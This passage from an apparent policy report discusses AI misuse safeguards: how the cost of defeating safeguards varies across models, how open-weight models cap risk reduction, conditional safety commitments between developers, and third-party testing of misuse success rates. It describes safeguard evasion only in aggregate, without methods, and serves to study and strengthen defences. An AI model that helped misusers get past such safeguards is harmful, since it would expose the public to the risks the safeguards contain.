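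*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) found that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between leading models, and proposed a minimum standard that all developers could meet with publicly known methods. Raising the weakest safeguards would help more than strengthening the best ones. If company A in the example cut misusers' success rate on its model from 3% to 1% while company B's stayed at 10%, nothing would change for a misuser who could use either model.

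A model outside the agreement limits how much safeguards on the other models can reduce risk. If an open-weight model gives misusers a 6% chance of success, safeguards at both companies prevent 4 attacks per 100 attempts, and the retention ratio is 0.57. Stronger safeguards on the two closed models would not lower the success rate further, but slower progress in open-weight models or protection against the attacks themselves would.

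Companies could also make their commitments conditional on each other. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' protections, and to delay its own models until it does. The promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is developing a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A company that makes such a promise need not fear being the only careful one. But the promise takes effect only once the others are already careful, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are. It therefore recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

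An outside body of this kind could also run the tests that a substitution claim needs. It could send the same requests to every developer's model and to the leading open-weight models, then give each developer the success rate of the best alternative. Developers would not have to guess at each other's safeguards, and a release that raised that rate could trigger a review of all their claims at once.
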